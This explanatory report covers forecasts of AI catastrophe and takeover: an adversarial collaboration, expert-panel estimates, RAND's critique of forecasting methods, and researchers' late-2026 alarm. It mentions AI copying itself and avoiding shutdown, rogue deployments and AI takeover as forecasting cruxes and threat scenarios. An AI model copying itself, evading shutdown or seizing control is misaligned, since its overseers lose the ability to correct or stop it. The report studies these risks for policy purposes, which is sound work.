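In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

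*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
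| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would have dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI, so the first two rows understate the chance of a takeover for anyone who thinks that future is likely. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as some kind of extremely bad outcome.

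Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they barely changed their views. The institute found deeper differences in how they reasoned. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

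The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 to only 21.5 percentage points. Even a useful crux may not move a sceptic very far. In one of the institute's examples, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent rises to 3.4 percent if a worrying event happens and falls to 0.4 percent if it doesn't.

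METR's 2026 finding about rogue deployments comes close to this crux, but it does not cover avoiding shutdown.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

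| Catastrophe by | If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 | If AI matches or beats the best humans by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The question covers any deadly catastrophe that AI directly causes, from a takeover to an engineered disease, so its results don't update the 2021 survey's comparison of scenarios. The panel also considered an outcome closer to concentrated power. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That is much higher than any figure in the table, though a country can become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize power.

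Turning the table into a single estimate requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. If the two futures were the only possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be 3.6 percent with a 20 percent chance of rapid progress and 8.4 percent with an 80 percent chance.

In 2025 the institute mistakenly reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. A critic on the EA Forum noticed that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. A panellist could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

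*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, with 2050 as the median year if that happened. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the two answers together imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The AI Futures Project gives similar odds for a comparable system before 2028.

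Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the equivalent task length for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### RAND's verdict on the forecasts

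Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets and numerical models for RAND. They found that nobody could check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI had not yet arrived. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more in predicting AGI.

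Test scores are a poor substitute for a track record. On MMLU, a broad exam that its designers meant to stay difficult, the best models went from 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, and later ones had similar scores near the top. Models may also have seen test questions during training. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its results.

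Sarma and colleagues are much more confident in the growth of computing power and investment than in any particular forecast date. They are also confident in the general shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, markets and models all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, since forecasters read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

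They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios, and asking how a policy would change the outcome instead of arguing over the predicted year. Governments should also decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Security measures should respond to an AI system's capabilities before it is released, whereas help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the programmes already exist.

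Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for a response. The first, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, has arguably happened, since Fable 5.2's agents built a working operating system in eight days. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. The closest public figure comes from Anthropic, where AI led 26 percent of research and development in August. Sarma and colleagues advise against making any response automatic, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little.

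Language models drafted most of the review's text. The human researchers found citations to papers that did not exist and claims stated more confidently than in their sources, so each researcher checked every reference. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. But the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which is awkward because the researchers want forecasters to be independent of AI companies.

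A single percentage can also mix up uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing information. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. Two people with the same information will seem to disagree if one reports only the lower number and the other reports only the higher one. Most uncertainty about AI risk is due to missing information, so a survey that reported both numbers would be more informative.

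### The reactions of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before led several well-known researchers to speak out. Paul Christiano warned in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

His warning stands out because he had long been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he defined this as a world in which the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly. A takeover in 2027 would therefore come before the economic signs that his earlier view led people to expect.

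Eli Lifland was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something closer to gradual disempowerment. This difference affects any comparison of these warnings with the 2023 project, which would have counted only extinction or collapse.

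Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 and thought that dismissing the possibility was clearly a mistake. But he worried that some people had begun to treat a 2027 arrival as the baseline. He thought humanity could realistically lose the ability to change course during 2027, though he considered this unlikely. He would be surprised but not shocked if AI still could not take over AI research by the end of 2028.

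These reactions are not a representative sample of expert opinion, because people who have just changed their minds have more reason to give talks and write posts than people whose views stayed the same. Most of these researchers were also responding to the same report about one company, so ten alarmed researchers may provide little more evidence than one. The expert panel's latest published forecasts of AGI and catastrophe predate METR's report. If the institute repeats those questions, the answers will show whether the alarm has spread beyond the people who follow AI timelines most closely.
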